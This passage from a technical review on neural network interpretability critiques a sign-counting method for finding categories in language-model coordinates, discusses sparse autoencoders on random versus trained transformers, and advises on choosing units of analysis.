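Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, a category's token outscored another token with a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. In models with random weights, few or no categories had a coordinate that passed the selection threshold, and random sets of example tokens never scored as high as the real categories. The method therefore detects structure that training created.

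Counting many weak signals can detect a feature in any direction, so this does not show that the structure lies along the native axes. For example, if a category shifts each of 900 independent coordinates by a quarter of a standard deviation, a single coordinate has the expected sign for 60% of the category's tokens and 50% of other tokens, and is almost useless alone. But the number of coordinates with the expected sign averages 540 for the category's tokens and 450 for other tokens, with a standard deviation of about 15, so it separates the two groups almost perfectly. Counting signs would work nearly as well after a random rotation, which keeps the length of the shift and spreads it over the new coordinates.

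Nalagatla does not report the obvious control, which is to repeat the whole procedure on randomly rotated axes. The paper's substitute tests have similar gaps. A trained linear classifier did only slightly better than counting signs, and its weights almost always had the signs that the individual coordinates suggested. One would expect both results on any axes whose coordinates are nearly uncorrelated. A small neural network did no better than the linear classifier, which shows that the categories are linearly readable, but a linear classifier can use any direction, not just the coordinate axes.

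Another result suggests that the method is not very sensitive to alignment. Nalagatla applied it to the hidden neurons of the MLP layers, whose axes are privileged, and found that they scored about as well as the residual coordinates. If the scores mainly reflected alignment, the neurons should have scored clearly higher.

The causal tests also suggest that the features are distributed. Nalagatla reversed the signs of a category's coordinates at one late layer while the model was generating text. In most cases this lowered the scores of the category's tokens by 5 to 24 points, while reversing the same number of random coordinates lowered them by at most about 4. Reversing a single coordinate had no effect, and the scores fell only when more than roughly 200 to 500 coordinates were reversed. A feature that needs hundreds of coordinates is not basis-aligned in the usual sense, even if one can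 read it without training.

A further control forced the coordinates to their expected signs. Most already had those signs, so this barely changed the vector. Nalagatla nevertheless takes the control's small effect as evidence that sign matters and size does not.

Nalagatla also compared the method with a published SAE for Gemma 3 4B. Counting signs over about 200 coordinates gave an average score of 0.952, against 0.824 for the best single SAE feature. A trained combination of 20 SAE features scored 0.958. Counting signs looks like a good way to detect a known category with little compute. But the comparison with the single SAE feature is an uneven test of the two bases, because it sets a combination of about 200 native units against one learned unit. The SAE was also trained on running text, whereas the test used isolated tokens.

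### Objections to learned dictionaries

An SAE can score well even if its directions are not ones the network learned to use. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Their SAEs kept the 32 largest strengths for each vector instead of penalising the sum of the strengths. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then had to recognise where they were active.

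Random and trained models had similar scores and reconstruction errors in many settings. Text is already sparse, since each word is absent from most positions, and the similarity may arise because a random network preserves or even amplifies that structure. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions were hardly better than chance.

An untrained layer can therefore have a dictionary of interpretable directions. This weakens arguments that use only average interpretability scores to support a learned basis, including part of the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues.

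Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and found a difference between trained and random models that does not appear in the usual average scores. In the random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models features became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers, which shows that the trained models had learned something more abstract. In the smallest models, however, the scores did differ between trained and random weights, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer. Causal tests avoid the problem in another way, because a random network cannot complete sentences and so has no such skill for an SAE's directions to explain.

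Another objection is that the sparsity term can prefer directions that do not match the network's own features. In the curvature and redness layer, the penalty for describing (2, 2) is 4 with the two native axes and 2.83 with the direction halfway between them. An SAE with room for a third direction can use the strengths

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and √2 · ReLU(a + b − 2).

If each property is either absent or at full strength, these three directions reconstruct every line exactly. The third direction is active only for red curves, and the other two are inactive for them. The dictionary therefore has a "red curve" feature and a "curve" feature that misses every red curve, although the network stores curvature and redness separately. Arora and colleagues list related problems, known as splitting and absorption, among their reasons for preferring neurons.

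The same example shows that a dictionary depends on choices made outside the network. If the SAE had room for only two directions, it would have to describe red curves by their two properties. A trained network has one set of neurons, but its dictionary can change with the dictionary's size, sparsity setting and random starting weights, since training from different starting weights can settle on different solutions. Finding similar features in separately trained networks would be some reassurance. Bricken and colleagues report similar features in different models and take this as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models. They remain agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

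### Choosing units for a component and a purpose

No single basis does best in all of these comparisons, and the choice depends on the researcher's goal. Tracing one behaviour requires units with large causal effects, and it matters less if they also respond to unrelated inputs. Cataloguing everything a layer represents requires units with one meaning each. Monitoring a single known property requires only one direction and enough labelled examples to find it.

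| Component and purpose | Units to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional channels, finding features | Single channels, then learned directions | Some features lie off the axes |
| MLP neurons, tracing one behaviour | Neurons, ranked with a reliable method | Each may have other roles |
| MLP neurons, cataloguing features | An SAE trained on the neurons' values | The dictionary depends on its settings |
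| Residual stream, cataloguing features | An SAE | Good scores can occur with random weights |
| Residual stream, detecting a known property | A direction fitted to labelled examples | The model may not use that direction |
| Residual stream, compression | Principal components | Ranked by variance, not by meaning |

The advice on MLP neurons is the least settled. Bricken and colleagues studied 512 ReLU neurons on varied text, while Arora and colleagues studied gated layers with 14,336 neurons on narrow tasks. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may hold more features without losing sparsity, which would make neurons in newer models better units than those in the older one. They did not test this, but one could by training otherwise identical models with and without gates and comparing their neurons with SAE features, both on single tasks and on ordinary text.
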